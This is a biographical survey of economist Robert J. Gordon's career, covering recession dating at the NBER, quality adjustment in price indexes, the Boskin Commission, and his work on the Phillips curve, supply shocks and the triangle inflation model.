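# Robert J. Gordon: career and work on prices, inflation and American productivity growth

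## Education, university posts and the dating of recessions

Robert J. Gordon (born September 3, 1940) is an American macroeconomist who has taught at Northwestern University since 1973. He has spent most of his career on three problems: how to measure prices, and with them real business investment, when the products on sale keep changing; what makes inflation rise and fall; and why American productivity grew so fast in the middle of the twentieth century and so much more slowly after about 1970. He started with prices, but most people outside economics know him for his work on productivity, through his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*.

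Output is everything an economy produces in a given period. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP) or, in older work, the closely related gross national product (GNP). Nominal output is output valued at the prices of the period in which it was produced. To calculate real output, statisticians remove the effect of price changes using a price index, which tracks the average price of a set of goods over time. Inflation is the rate at which that average rises. Labor productivity is real output per hour worked.

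Suppose an economy makes only bread. It sells 100 loaves at $2.00 in one year and 105 loaves at $2.20 in the next. Nominal output rises 15.5 percent, from $200 to $231. The price index rises 10 percent, so real output in the second year is $231 divided by 1.10, or $210, which is 5 percent more than in the first. If people also work 2 percent more hours, labor productivity rises about 3 percent.

Nobody can count all the loaves in a real economy, so statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index based on a sample of prices. Any error in the index therefore causes an error in measured growth. If they had put the rise in bread prices at 12 percent instead of 10, they would have reported real growth of about 3 percent and productivity growth of only 1 percent, even though the same bakers had produced the same amount of bread.

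Wellisz (2017), in *Prophet of Pessimism*, a profile of Gordon for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives average growth in American labor productivity as 2.82 percent a year in the half-century before 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the first rate and about 43 years at the second.

### From Harvard to Northwestern

Gordon comes from a family of economists. His parents, Robert Aaron Gordon and Margaret Gordon, were both prominent in the field at the University of California, Berkeley, and his younger brother David taught economics at the New School for Social Research in New York. He did not set out to join them. He went to Harvard intending to major in history and changed his mind after getting a B in one course. History, he told Wellisz, had "too many different possible answers", though he allowed that the B might have been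 the real reason. (He got back to it eventually. For years he has taught Northwestern freshmen a seminar on the two world wars, which has economics in its title and is, by his own account, mostly about the wars.)

Gordon received his degree in economics from Harvard in 1962, according to his curriculum vitae (Gordon, 2024). He then spent two years at Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, and earned a first-class degree in philosophy, politics and economics in 1964. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1967, with a thesis on the measurement of real investment. His adviser was Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel Prize for his work on economic growth.

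He taught at Harvard for a year as an assistant professor, then moved to the University of Chicago at the same rank in 1968 and stayed until 1973. While at Chicago, he co-edited the *Journal of Political Economy* from 1970. Northwestern hired him as a full professor in 1973. He has held its Stanley G. Harris chair in the social sciences since 1987, and he ran the economics department from 1992 to 1996. In March 2024, aged 83, he still listed the chair as his current post.

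Gordon was treasurer of the Econometric Society, the main international body for mathematical and statistical economics, from 1975 to 2005, and its members elected him a fellow in 1977. From 1999 to 2021 he sat on the advisory committee of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles GDP. In the mid-1990s he served on the Boskin Commission, which examined the consumer price index for the Senate. The American Economic Association made him a Distinguished Fellow in 2014, an award that, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern economist receives lifetime achievement award* (2014), goes to four economists a year for lifetime research. The American Economic Association's *Robert Gordon, Distinguished Fellow 2014* singles out his "careful attention to issues of measurement" and also mentions his sideline in the economics of airlines. His first published article,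 in 1965, was about airline costs.

### The Business Cycle Dating Committee

Gordon has also spent more than four decades helping to decide when American recessions begin and end. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, keeps the chronology that economists, newspapers and government agencies use, though no law gives it this job. Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, call it the "quasi-official arbiter" and know of no rival set of modern dates that gets much attention. The NBER published its first dates in 1929, and for decades afterwards its researchers published new ones in books and articles with little explanation. In 1978 the bureau set up a formal committee. Martin Feldstein, who ran and largely rebuilt the NBER in those years, appointed its members and chose the Stanford economist Robert Hall as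 chair, a post Hall held until 2024.

Some biographical accounts say Gordon served on the committee from 1978. He was a member by June 3, 1980, when the committee announced its first turning point. In *The Timing and Severity of the 1980 Recession*, Zarnowitz and Moore (1983) name him and themselves among its seven members. He took part in the decisions on the 2020 recession and still listed his membership in 2024.

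The committee identifies peaks, the months when economic activity stops rising and starts to fall, and troughs, the months when it stops falling. By convention, the peak month is the last month of the expansion and the trough month is the last month of the recession. To count as a recession, a fall must be significant, spread across the economy, and longer than a few months. The committee treats depth, diffusion and duration as partly interchangeable, so a very deep fall can count even if it is short.

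Six monthly series carry most of the evidence, as the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains:

- real personal income, leaving out transfers such as government benefits, which are income to the people who get them but do not come from producing anything
- the number of jobs on employers' payrolls outside farming
- employment as measured by a survey of households
- real consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for price changes
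- industrial production

In recent decades the members have given the most weight to the first two, but they follow no formula. They look at where each series turned and argue about the cases in which the turning points differ.

Many people define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP, a simpler rule that the NBER has never accepted. The 1980 recession shows why. Real GNP fell in only one quarter that year, so the rule would not have counted it as a recession. But in that quarter real GNP fell at an annual rate of 9.9 percent, then a record, and the total drop was larger than in three of the six earlier recessions since the Second World War. Zarnowitz and Moore also checked twenty broad measures of output, income, jobs and sales, and found that fourteen had peaked in January or February. GDP also comes out quarterly, so it cannot identify the month of a peak. The committee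 named January as the peak when it met in June 1980, before the published figures showed any fall in real GNP.

That was quick by the committee's standards. It usually announces a turning point long after it happens. Readers can work out the delays for later recessions from the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*.

| Turning point | Announced | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 |
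| Peak, March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 |
| Trough, November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| Peak, December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 |
| Trough, June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| Peak, February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 |
| Trough, April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |

Part of the reason is that agencies revise their statistics, and the committee would rather be late than have to change a date. Before announcing a trough, the members must also be confident enough in the recovery that they would call a fall in activity the next day a new recession rather than part of the old one. When activity hit bottom in July 1980 and peaked again only a year later, the committee counted the declines before and after as separate recessions.

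Deciding when a recession ended can be difficult when output and employment move differently. The committee waited until July 2003 to declare that the recession had ended in November 2001. By then real GDP was 3.3 percent above its level before the recession, but payroll employment had not begun to recover. The committee relied on GDP because it is the broader measure, though people who had lost jobs in 2001 and were still looking for work could reasonably have disagreed.

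### The recession of 2020

The committee identified the unusual pandemic recession faster than any earlier one. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) put the peak in February, ending an expansion of 128 months, the longest in a record going back to 1854. Nobody could have applied the two-quarter rule yet, because the second quarter still had three weeks left, but the rule wasn't really needed. Frankel (2020), who had served on the committee in earlier years, wrote in *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession*, "We all knew about the recession already". Consumer spending and real income less transfers had both peaked sharply in February, and employment had dropped by March.

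The trough was also easy to date, because every series pointed to April 2020. The payroll survey needed some care because it counts people as employed if their employer is paying them, even if they aren't working, and many workers were on paid furlough that spring. The committee therefore also checked the household survey, which excludes those workers, and found the same month. It announced the date fifteen months later in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021). Gordon was one of the eight members who made the decision.

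The members had to decide whether this was a recession at all, because it lasted only two months, from February to April 2020, and the NBER's definition requires a decline of more than a few months. The shortest previous recession, in 1980, had lasted six. They decided that the fall in jobs and production was so large and widespread that its brevity did not matter. This seems right, since a definition that left out the spring of 2020 would be hard to defend, but it also shows how much the definition depends on the judgment of the people applying it. The members also noted that a trough means only that the economy has stopped getting worse, not that it is back to normal.

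Christina and David Romer, who both served on the committee with Gordon, tested its judgment-based recession dates with a statistical model that divides the quarters since 1947 into two groups using only the growth rate of GDP. The model could have split the data into slightly good and slightly bad years, but in one group GDP grew at an average annual rate of 3.9 percent and in the other it shrank at 1.6 percent. The economy was in the shrinking group 14 percent of the time, for a little over three quarters at a stretch. Those periods closely match the committee's recessions, so its dates do reflect a real difference in how the economy behaves.

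Romer and Romer also think the definition of a recession needs work. The committee looks for falls in activity, but they would prefer it to look for rises in slack, the gap between what an economy produces and what it normally could. A shock that takes three points off growth leaves output rising if normal growth is 4 percent a year, but makes output fall by 2 percent if normal growth is 1 percent. The second case looks like a recession, though output is no further below normal than in the first. This difference mattered little in the fast-growing decades after the war, but it matters more if slow growth of the kind Gordon has described continues.

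### Business cycles before 1929

In his own research on cycles, Gordon has mostly compared them over long periods. In 1986 he edited *The American Business Cycle: Continuity and Change*, a large NBER volume, and wrote its chapter on investment from 1919 to 1983 with John Veitch. The book also includes *The Development and Role of the National Bureau's Business Cycle Chronologies*, a history of the bureau's dates by Moore and Zarnowitz (1986), two of his colleagues on the committee.

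Recessions before and after 1929 are hard to compare because both the dating methods and the output data differ. The NBER dated the earlier recessions from written accounts of business conditions and a few indexes that measured activity relative to its trend. Christina Romer has pointed out that removing the trend tends to move peaks earlier and troughs later, which makes these recessions look longer than they would under modern methods. The official national accounts start in 1929, so economists have to estimate earlier GNP from partial records, chiefly of the production of physical goods.

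Economists had long believed that business cycles became much milder after the Second World War. In the 1980s Romer argued that much of this improvement was an illusion, because the standard prewar figures assumed that total output varied as much as the output of goods, when services are steadier. Her own estimates made prewar cycles only slightly more severe than postwar ones. Gordon and Nathan Balke responded in 1989 with a new set of prewar estimates, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* alongside a paper of hers. Neither side could observe the missing output, so they disagreed about which data to use in its place. Gordon and Balke added direct evidence on construction, transport and communications, which the production of goods does not capture well. They found, in line with the traditional view, that real output was considerably more volatile before the Depression than after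 1945.

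## Measuring prices when products change

Real output is easy to measure for bread, because this year's loaf is much like last year's. It is harder to measure for machines, cars and televisions, which change from model to model. When a new model costs more than the one it replaces, part of the increase may reflect better quality. Counting that part as inflation overstates the rise in prices and so understates real output. To avoid this, statisticians have to remove the part of each price change that reflects a better or worse product, a step economists call quality adjustment.

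Suppose a factory buys 100 machines a year. Last year's model cost $1,000. This year's costs $1,100, and $60 of the extra $100 pays for better performance. Spending on machines rises from $100,000 to $110,000. Without quality adjustment, the price index rises 10 percent and real investment does not grow. With quality adjustment, the index rises only 4 percent, and real investment is $110,000 divided by 1.04, or about $105,800, 5.8 percent more than last year. If this happened every year for twenty years, adjusted real investment would triple, while the unadjusted figure would stay the same.

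An index can also understate inflation if it ignores changes in size, as when a chocolate bar shrinks and its price stays the same.

### From buildings to equipment

Gordon started on this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Problems in the Measurement of Real Investment in the U.S. Private Economy*. Buildings are especially hard to price because hardly any two are the same, so nobody can look up what last year's factory would cost this year. Statisticians often use what builders pay for labor and materials instead. But if builders learn to put up the same factory in fewer hours, its price can fall relative to those costs, and a cost index won't show the drop. According to Wellisz, Gordon developed a new method of estimating construction costs in the thesis. Gordon published *A New View of Real Investment in Structures, 1919–65* in 1968 and an article on capital missing from the wartime accounts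 in 1969.

He then spent about twenty years on equipment. He had meant only to collect other people's research, but most of the existing studies covered short periods and used list prices, which hide discounts, so he gathered his own data. He finished a first draft in 1974 and published *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices* in 1990. In 2014, the American Economic Association still called it the standard reference on its subject.

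*Introduction and Summary of Findings*, the opening chapter of Gordon (1990), describes 25,650 price quotations for 1947 to 1983, nearly all from outside the government's surveys. The largest group came from the Sears mail-order catalog, which printed a picture, a specification and a price for each item. *Consumer Reports* supplied prices, energy use and repair records for household appliances. For larger equipment, Gordon used the prices airlines paid for aircraft, the costs of almost every nonnuclear power plant in the country, trade guides to used cars and tractors, computer magazines, and data from the telephone company AT&T.

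For most of the catalog items, he compared only models that were identical in two successive years, then linked the yearly changes together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the official price indexes, also used this matched-model method. The method holds quality constant, but it doesn't compare a new model with the one it replaces, so it misses any change in value for money between the two.

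Where he had many models for each year, as with refrigerators, tractors and computers, he used hedonic regression. This statistical method treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what buyers pay for each one. In a common form, the equation for a refrigerator might be

log(price) = a(year) + b × capacity + c × (has a freezer) + error

The coefficients b and c measure how much each characteristic adds to the price. The change in a(year) from one year to the next is the price change for a refrigerator whose characteristics stay the same. If each extra cubic foot adds 4 percent to the price, and a new model is two cubic feet larger and 11 percent more expensive, then about 8 percentage points of the increase are due to quality and about 3 to inflation.

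In the 1960s many economists expected hedonic regression to make matching obsolete. Gordon ended up less enthusiastic. A regression can value only the characteristics in the equation, and a car has too many that are hard to measure, such as handling and comfort. It also compares models on sale at the same time, so it cannot estimate the value of an improvement made to every model at once, such as better energy efficiency.

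Gordon adjusted for energy use separately where he had the data. He treated two machines as equivalent if they could earn their owner the same revenue, net of operating costs, at fixed prices for output and fuel. If a new aircraft costs 10 percent more but can earn 30 percent more net revenue, its real price has fallen. Gordon's aircraft index fell in this way as jets replaced propeller planes. He could check it against an index that measured quality by the resale value of used aircraft, which fell even faster.

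### How far the official index was off

Gordon's index for business equipment rose 2.9 percentage points a year more slowly than the official one from 1947 to 1983, though the gap varied widely. For consumer durables, such as cars and appliances, the gap was 1.5 points, partly because he had new data for only half of that spending and accepted the official indexes for the rest.

| Type of equipment | Gordon's index minus the official one, 1947–83 (points a year) |
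|---|---|
| Office and computing machinery | −9.3 |
| Aircraft | −8.3 |
| Communication equipment | −5.8 |
| Engines and turbines | −3.5 |
| Cars bought by businesses | −1.3 |
| Farm machinery other than tractors | −0.7 |
| All equipment | −2.9 |

Some of the gaps between the official indexes and other price records are hard to explain. The official index for diesel engines more than doubled between 1947 and 1972, but the leading manufacturer, which itself reported prices to the BLS, sent Gordon price schedules that showed no change. The BLS index for electronic calculators fell by about half between 1969 and 1975, while shop prices fell by at least 90 percent. Gordon could not find out what had gone wrong, because the BLS keeps individual price reports confidential.

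With Gordon's index, real equipment investment grew 6.1 percent a year instead of 3.2. Equipment's share of output almost tripled in the new figures, although economists had long thought that investment was a roughly constant share. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain, was only 0.17 percentage points a year lower. The change was small because better machines add both to the output of the firms that make them and to the capital of the firms that use them, and these effects on measured productivity largely cancel. The new indexes explained very little of the slowdown in total factor productivity growth after 1973.

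Experts at the BLS objected to the 1974 draft because about a tenth of its comparisons matched small Sears items for home use with industrial versions. Gordon tightened the matches and added more heavy equipment. He also looked at twelve kinds of machinery that the BLS tracked in several sizes, and found that from 1967 to 1983 prices rose 181 percent for the smallest size and 179 percent for the largest, which seems to answer the objection well. Coverage is a more serious limitation, since he had no new prices for about 23 percent of equipment and assumed that the official index was as wrong there as it was for related products. Still, across 22 categories and three periods, his index rose faster than the official one in only five of 66 cases, so the direction of the error isn't in much doubt. He made no claim about food, clothing or services, and therefore none about inflation as a whole.

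### The Boskin Commission

That larger question came up in 1995 because of the federal budget. To protect people from inflation, Congress had tied Social Security, other benefits and income-tax brackets to the consumer price index (CPI). If the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living, the government was paying out too much and collecting too little, and the error grew every year. That June, the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists to estimate how large the error was. Michael Boskin of Stanford chaired the group, which also included Gordon, Ellen Dulberger of IBM, and Zvi Griliches and Dale Jorgenson of Harvard. They had no research budget, so they relied mostly on existing studies, including Gordon's.

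The *Final Report of the Advisory Commission to Study the Consumer Price Index* (Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues, 1996) concluded in December 1996 that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Gordon (2006) breaks down this estimate in his retrospective, *The Boskin Commission Report*.

| Source of bias | What the CPI missed | Points a year |
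|---|---|---|
| Upper-level substitution | Shoppers buy apples when bananas get more expensive | 0.15 |
| Lower-level substitution | Shoppers switch from one variety of apple to another | 0.25 |
| Outlet substitution | Shoppers move to cheaper stores | 0.10 |
| Quality change and new products | Products improve, or enter the index years late | 0.60 |
| Total | | 1.10 |

The three kinds of substitution bias arose because the CPI priced a fixed basket of goods, which the BLS updated only about once a decade. A cost-of-living index instead measures how much money people need to stay as well off as before. When a price rises, people can offset part of the increase by buying something else, so the cost of the old basket rises faster than the cost of living.

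The BLS added new products to the CPI so late that the index missed most of their early price declines. Room air conditioners were selling widely in 1951 but did not enter the index until 1964. The video recorder entered in 1987, after its price had fallen from about $1,000 to $200.

To estimate the quality component, the commission divided the CPI into 27 categories and judged each separately. It found no reason to assume bias in eight of them. The evidence for the rest was uneven. For appliances and televisions, the members could use Gordon's model-by-model comparisons, and for heart attacks they had a study that priced treatments by the extra life they gave patients. For food, they mostly asked what shoppers would pay for the wider choice in a modern supermarket. They settled on 10 percent over thirty years for most groceries, or 0.3 points a year. Under the commission's weights, its judgments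 about food and drink account for only about 0.05 of the 0.6 points, so a reader who rejects them can still accept most of the total.

### Money and politics

Just under a third of federal spending rose automatically with consumer prices. Boskin and his colleagues cited Congressional Budget Office projections that a bias of 1.1 points would add $148 billion to the deficit in 2006 and $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008. They estimated that only Social Security, health care and defense would cost the government more than the bias. They suggested Congress could subtract some or all of the bias from the yearly adjustments.

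This would have meant smaller increases in retirees' checks, and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, fought it hard. Congress did not adopt the idea, known as "CPI minus X". In a talk ten years later, *The Boskin Commission One Decade Later*, Gordon (2006) attributed the heavy publicity to the commission's attempt to both measure the bias and urge a correction for it. He remembered almost as many television cameras at the press conference as Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, used to attract.

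The BLS did change the index, in some cases along lines it had already planned:

- From 1997 it priced hospital care by the treatment rather than by inputs such as a day in a bed.
- It adopted hedonic regression for personal computers in 1998 and for televisions in 1999.
- In January 1999 it began using geometric means to average prices within categories that make up about 61 percent of spending. If one of two equally popular apples doubles in price and the other stays the same, the ordinary average rises 50 percent and the geometric mean 41 percent, which allows for some shoppers switching.
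- From 2002 it updated the basket every two years.

The geometric means alone lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 points a year. In testimony on the CPI, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget put the total effect of the changes at about 0.35 points and noted that it passed into benefits and taxes "with little notice or controversy". The changes made about a third of the correction that had caused an uproar.

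### Was the figure right?

Critics objected mainly to the quality component, and few disputed the estimates of substitution bias. BLS officials said that the commission had paid too little attention to products that got worse and had not given the bureau enough credit for adjustments it already made. Others disliked the commission's rough calculations and its practice of applying findings about one product to another. Jack Triplett had argued since the 1970s that official indexes could just as easily err downward. In *The Boskin Commission Report After a Decade* (2006), he still thought the commission might have overstated the bias from quality change, though he credited it with prompting other countries to open their price statistics to outside review. A few economists, including Jerry Hausman and William Nordhaus, complained that the commission had undervalued new products.

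In his retrospective, Gordon replied that for most categories the commission had compared independent price data with the published CPI, so the comparison already included the bureau's adjustments. That answer holds for appliances but not for food or motor fuel, where the commission added an estimate of bias. For those categories, he argued instead that assuming a bias of exactly zero is also a guess. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how large a better guess should be.

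Gordon also revised the commission's figures. The BLS had begun publishing the chained CPI, a second index whose basket changes as people's spending changes. From 2000 to 2006 it rose 0.38 points a year more slowly than the regular CPI, even though the regular basket was by then much more up to date. Gordon concluded that upper-level substitution bias in 1995–96 had been 0.45 to 0.50 points, about three times the commission's estimate. He cut the quality component from 0.6 to 0.4 because of his new research on clothing and rents. Together, these changes raised the estimate of total bias to 1.2 or 1.3 points.

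Gordon was defending a report he had helped to write, but the evidence from the chained CPI did not depend on his judgment. That evidence strengthened the part of the report that had drawn the least criticism, while his new research supported the critics on quality. He estimated the remaining bias in 2006 at about 0.8 points, or at least 1.0 with a proper allowance for new products and longer lives. *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath* (Gordon, 2000) had given a lower estimate of about 0.65 points once the BLS finished its planned changes.

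### Bruegel's peasants and the price of dresses

Gordon had gone back to clothing and rents because of a problem with extending a large upward bias into the distant past. If true inflation is 1.5 percentage points a year lower than measured inflation, then real incomes have grown 1.5 points a year faster than the records show, and people in the past must have been poorer than the records suggest. Nordhaus and Charles Hulten noticed that over two centuries this makes Americans in 1800 implausibly poor. Gordon extended the calculation to 1569, the year the Flemish painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died. Compounded over more than four centuries, the bias shrinks estimated incomes by a factor of over 600. The typical person in 1569 would have had $5.60 a year in modern money, enough for 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day and nothing else. Yet the people in Bruegel's paintings look well fed and have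 solid houses. Gordon called this the Hulten/Bruegel paradox and resolved it by arguing that the bias must have been zero or negative at some time in the past.

To test this for clothing, he used women's dresses from the Sears catalogs of 1914 to 1988 and calculated two indexes from the same data. The hedonic index rose 2.9 points a year faster than the matched-model index and 1.3 points faster than the CPI for dresses. Sears had raised prices when it changed styles, and the matched-model index leaves out those increases because it compares only identical dresses. Gordon concluded that the CPI for clothing was about right until 1947 and then understated inflation by 1.5 to 2 points a year until 1988. The commission had assumed an upward bias of 1 point for clothing, based on his earlier matched-model work with the same catalogs.

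The equipment index in Gordon's 1990 book does not seem to have the same problem, although matched models from Sears made up 38 percent of it. In the book he also compared similar models two or three decades apart, and those comparisons generally showed prices rising even less than his index did. Unlike new dresses, which were often just more expensive, new machines tended to be better value than the ones they replaced.

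Rents matter more than clothes because the BLS also uses them to estimate homeowners' housing costs. The commission had already noticed that the average rent paid by working-class families quadrupled between 1950 and 1973, while the CPI for rent less than doubled. Better housing explained part of the difference, but the members had no measure of how much. Gordon and Todd van Goethem later examined rents from 1914 to 2003, using evidence that included a large survey that covered the same apartments every two years. They found that the CPI had understated rent increases by roughly 1 percentage point a year for most of that time. The error was largest in the first decades after the Second World War and had shrunk to about a third of a point by 1995–2003. Correcting it raises estimates of past inflation and lowers estimates of real income growth, so earlier generations appear less poor than the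 commission's figure would imply if extended backward.

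## Inflation, unemployment and the textbook

In 1969, while still collecting equipment prices, Gordon began forecasting inflation for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Forecasters then relied on the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and the rate of wage or price inflation. A. W. Phillips had shown in 1958 that British wages since 1861 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, later Gordon's thesis adviser, looked for the same pattern in American data and presented it as a menu, from which a government could choose less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. (Irving Fisher had found a similar relation in 1926 and published it in an obscure journal. As co-editor of the *Journal of Political Economy*, Gordon (2008), in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, recalls, he decided to reprint the article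 and gave it a more dramatic title, "I Discovered the Phillips Curve".)

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in 1967 and 1968 that the menu would not last. If everyone expects inflation of 1 percent and the government pushes unemployment down until inflation reaches 3 percent, workers and firms come to expect 3 percent and build it into wages and prices. The same low unemployment then brings 5 percent inflation. Inflation keeps rising until unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate. This is the natural rate hypothesis, and events soon seemed to support it. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent from 1966 to 1970, and inflation climbed from under 2 percent in 1963 to 5.5 percent in 1970.

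### Testing the natural rate hypothesis

Gordon tested the hypothesis by estimating how much wages rise when expected inflation goes up by one percentage point. Goutsmedt and Rubin (2018), in *Robert J. Gordon and the introduction of the natural rate hypothesis*, follow his estimates from paper to paper. Since he could not observe expectations, he used a weighted average of past consumer price increases. He based the weights on how interest rates had responded to past inflation, and about 70 percent of the weight fell on the latest year. In 1970 he found that wages rose by 0.45 points for each point of expected inflation.

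Suppose prices follow wages one for one, and a drop in unemployment adds 1 point to yearly wage growth for as long as it lasts. Inflation rises by 1 point. If the coefficient on expected inflation is 0.45, wage growth rises by another 0.45 points once people expect the higher inflation, then by 0.45 of that, or about 0.2 points, and so on. Inflation eventually settles 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 points, higher. With a coefficient of 0.6, it settles 2.5 points higher. With a coefficient of 1, each round adds another full point, so inflation keeps rising.

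Gordon therefore read 0.45 as evidence for a lasting trade-off. In his 1970 model, unemployment of 3.8 percent, the Nixon administration's figure for full employment, corresponded to steady inflation of 5.3 percent. A year later his estimate was 0.6, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 0.9, which excluded 1 but allowed a multiplier anywhere from 1.4 to 10. How favorable the trade-off was therefore remained very uncertain, and Gordon said the estimate was not precise.

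Gordon was confident enough to attack the administration's plan to slow the economy temporarily. He argued that if every unemployment rate had its own steady inflation rate, inflation would rise again when unemployment fell. In 1971 he estimated that the slowdown had reduced inflation by 1 percentage point and cost about $100 billion in lost output. He also thought people could live quite comfortably with 5 percent inflation once they expected it.

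### Why he changed his mind

The coefficient kept rising as new data came in. By 1972 it was 0.4 for the early part of Gordon's sample and almost 0.8 for the latest part. He tried a compromise in which the coefficient rose with inflation and reached 1 when inflation was about 7 percent. This made some sense, because people can ignore low inflation but start putting cost-of-living clauses into their contracts when it climbs. The compromise also fitted the Depression, when unemployment stayed above 8.5 percent for twelve years without the accelerating fall in prices that a strict reading of Friedman would imply.

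Gordon then dropped the compromise and set the coefficient at 1 in the wage equation of *The Impact of Aggregate Demand on Prices* (1975).

Gordon later gave two reasons for abandoning the trade-off. The first was the rising coefficient, which he says had reached 1 in several papers by 1972. The second, more important to him, was a "simple but devastating" objection that Thomas Sargent had published in 1971. Tests like Gordon's could not separate how much wages respond to expected inflation from how much of past inflation people expect to continue. If workers insist on full compensation for expected inflation but expect only 45 percent of a past rise to last, the test gives a coefficient of 1 × 0.45 = 0.45. Gordon had assumed that workers expected all of it to last, but bursts of inflation in the 1950s and early 1960s had tended to fade, so workers would have been sensible to expect less.

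Goutsmedt and Rubin find this account too simple. In 1972 Gordon still reported no evidence of a coefficient as high as 1 in his sample, and his compromise model reached 1 only at inflation rates the United States did not have until 1973. He adopted the natural rate hypothesis in 1975 without explaining why, and did not publish an estimate close to 1 until 1977. Sargent's objection cannot explain the change, because it showed only that the old tests could not reject the hypothesis and gave no reason to believe it.

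The two historians suspect Friedman filled it. Gordon had attended Friedman's workshop at Chicago, and in his 1978 textbook he thanked Friedman for views that had "seemed outrageous" when he arrived and "remarkably sensible" when he left five years later. This suggests Friedman influenced him, but Gordon published all his evidence against the hypothesis while he was at Chicago, so any influence took years to work. The inflation of 1973–74 probably mattered too, because forecasters then needed a model of what happens when inflation exceeds 7 percent.

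Gordon disagreed with Friedman on policy. Friedman wanted the central bank to increase the money supply at a constant rate and otherwise leave the economy alone. Gordon replied that long-term contracts keep wages and prices from adjusting quickly, so an economy left alone can go through years of needless unemployment. In 1977 he calculated that getting inflation down to 2 percent by holding output about 6 percent below its potential would take until 1986 and cost more than $1 trillion. He wanted the Federal Reserve to fight recessions by aiming for the natural rate of unemployment, which he then put at about 5.5 percent, and closing only part of the gap at a time. To lower unemployment further, the government would have to reduce the natural rate itself, for example by training unskilled workers.

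### Crop failures and oil shocks

Between 1973 and 1975, inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States, a combination called stagflation. Oil went from $3 to $12 a barrel, and food prices soared. In *Alternative Responses of Policy to External Supply Shocks*, Gordon (1975) used the example of a crop failure to work out how a shortage of one product could cause a recession in the rest of the economy.

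Suppose people spend $100 billion a year on food and $900 billion on everything else, and a tenth of the crop fails. People don't cut back much on food when it gets more expensive. If a 1 percent price rise reduces demand by only 0.2 percent, the price has to rise 50 percent to reduce demand by 10 percent. Buyers then get 10 percent less food at a 50 percent higher price, so they spend roughly 40 percent more on it, or $140 billion. If total spending stays at $1,000 billion, only $860 billion is left for everything else. With other prices and wages fixed, other industries have to cut output by $40 billion and lay people off. Including the $10 billion of lost food, the economy loses $50 billion of output.

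The central bank cannot bring back the crops, but it can prevent the other $40 billion of losses by letting total spending rise 4 percent, which economists call accommodating the shock. The danger is that higher food prices will push up wages. In a simulated three-year crop failure, accommodation permanently raised consumer prices by almost 4 percent when people built the temporary inflation into their expectations. When contracts tied wages fully to the CPI, accommodation doubled the price level in about three years. If the shortage was permanent, as with a lasting oil cartel, accommodation permanently raised the inflation rate. Gordon would have preferred to subsidize other products, which would both save jobs and hold down prices, but he admitted that subsidies would be hard to arrange quickly and to pay for.

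Phelps independently developed a similar model, published in 1978, and Gramlich (1979) built on both models to study policy toward supply shocks. Economists still disagree about how much a central bank should do about them. Bordo and Levy (2025), in *Monetary Policy Responses to Shocks*, judge that the Federal Reserve has generally responded badly to shocks, partly because it has misjudged their effects. That is a problem for Gordon's remedy, which works only if officials can tell how large a shock is and how long it will last.

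### The textbook

Gordon combined the natural rate and supply shocks in *Macroeconomics*, an intermediate university textbook he published in 1978, which reached its twelfth edition in 2012. In its central model, for any given growth in spending, higher inflation means slower growth in real output. If spending grows 8 percent a year and an oil shock pushes inflation from 5 percent to 9, output goes from growing about 3 percent to shrinking about 1 percent, and people lose their jobs. Students could use this model to explain the Depression, when spending collapsed. They could also use it to explain 1974–75, when supply collapsed, which the simple trade-off between inflation and unemployment of the 1960s could not account for.

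Gordon shares credit for this with Rudiger Dornbusch and Stanley Fischer, whose rival textbook, published the same year, also combined the natural rate with supply shocks. Both books used versions of a diagram that, by Gordon's account, goes back to a handout Dornbusch gave his students at Chicago's business school in early 1975.

The first editions differed in why unemployment could depart from the natural rate. Gordon used Friedman's explanation, in which workers accept jobs because they haven't noticed that prices have gone up. Dornbusch and Fischer assumed that wages and prices were slow to change. Gordon switched to assuming that wages were slow to change in his third edition in 1984. In *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve* (2018), he dismisses Friedman's version as a theory of "smart firms and dumb workers", since workers go shopping almost every day and would notice higher prices.

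Gordon continued to favor the 1978 approach. In a passage quoted in the Money Illusion blog post *Robert Gordon on reasoning from a price change*, he complains that newer models leave out supply shocks and blur the difference between what people expect and what their existing contracts oblige them to do.

### The triangle model

Gordon published the full statistical version of his theory in 1982 and called it the triangle model, because it explains inflation by inertia, demand and supply. In simplified form:

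p(t) = a₁p(t−1) + a₂p(t−2) + … + b[U(t) − N(t)] + cz(t) + e(t)

- p(t) is inflation in the current quarter, and p(t−1), p(t−2) and so on are inflation in earlier quarters, going back as far as six years. These terms represent inertia.
- U(t) is the unemployment rate and N(t) is the NAIRU, the rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The gap between them represents demand, and b is negative, about −0.6 in his 2008 estimates.
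- z(t) stands for supply shocks, such as changes in the relative prices of food, energy and imports. It is zero when there are none.
- e(t) is the part of inflation that the other terms do not explain.

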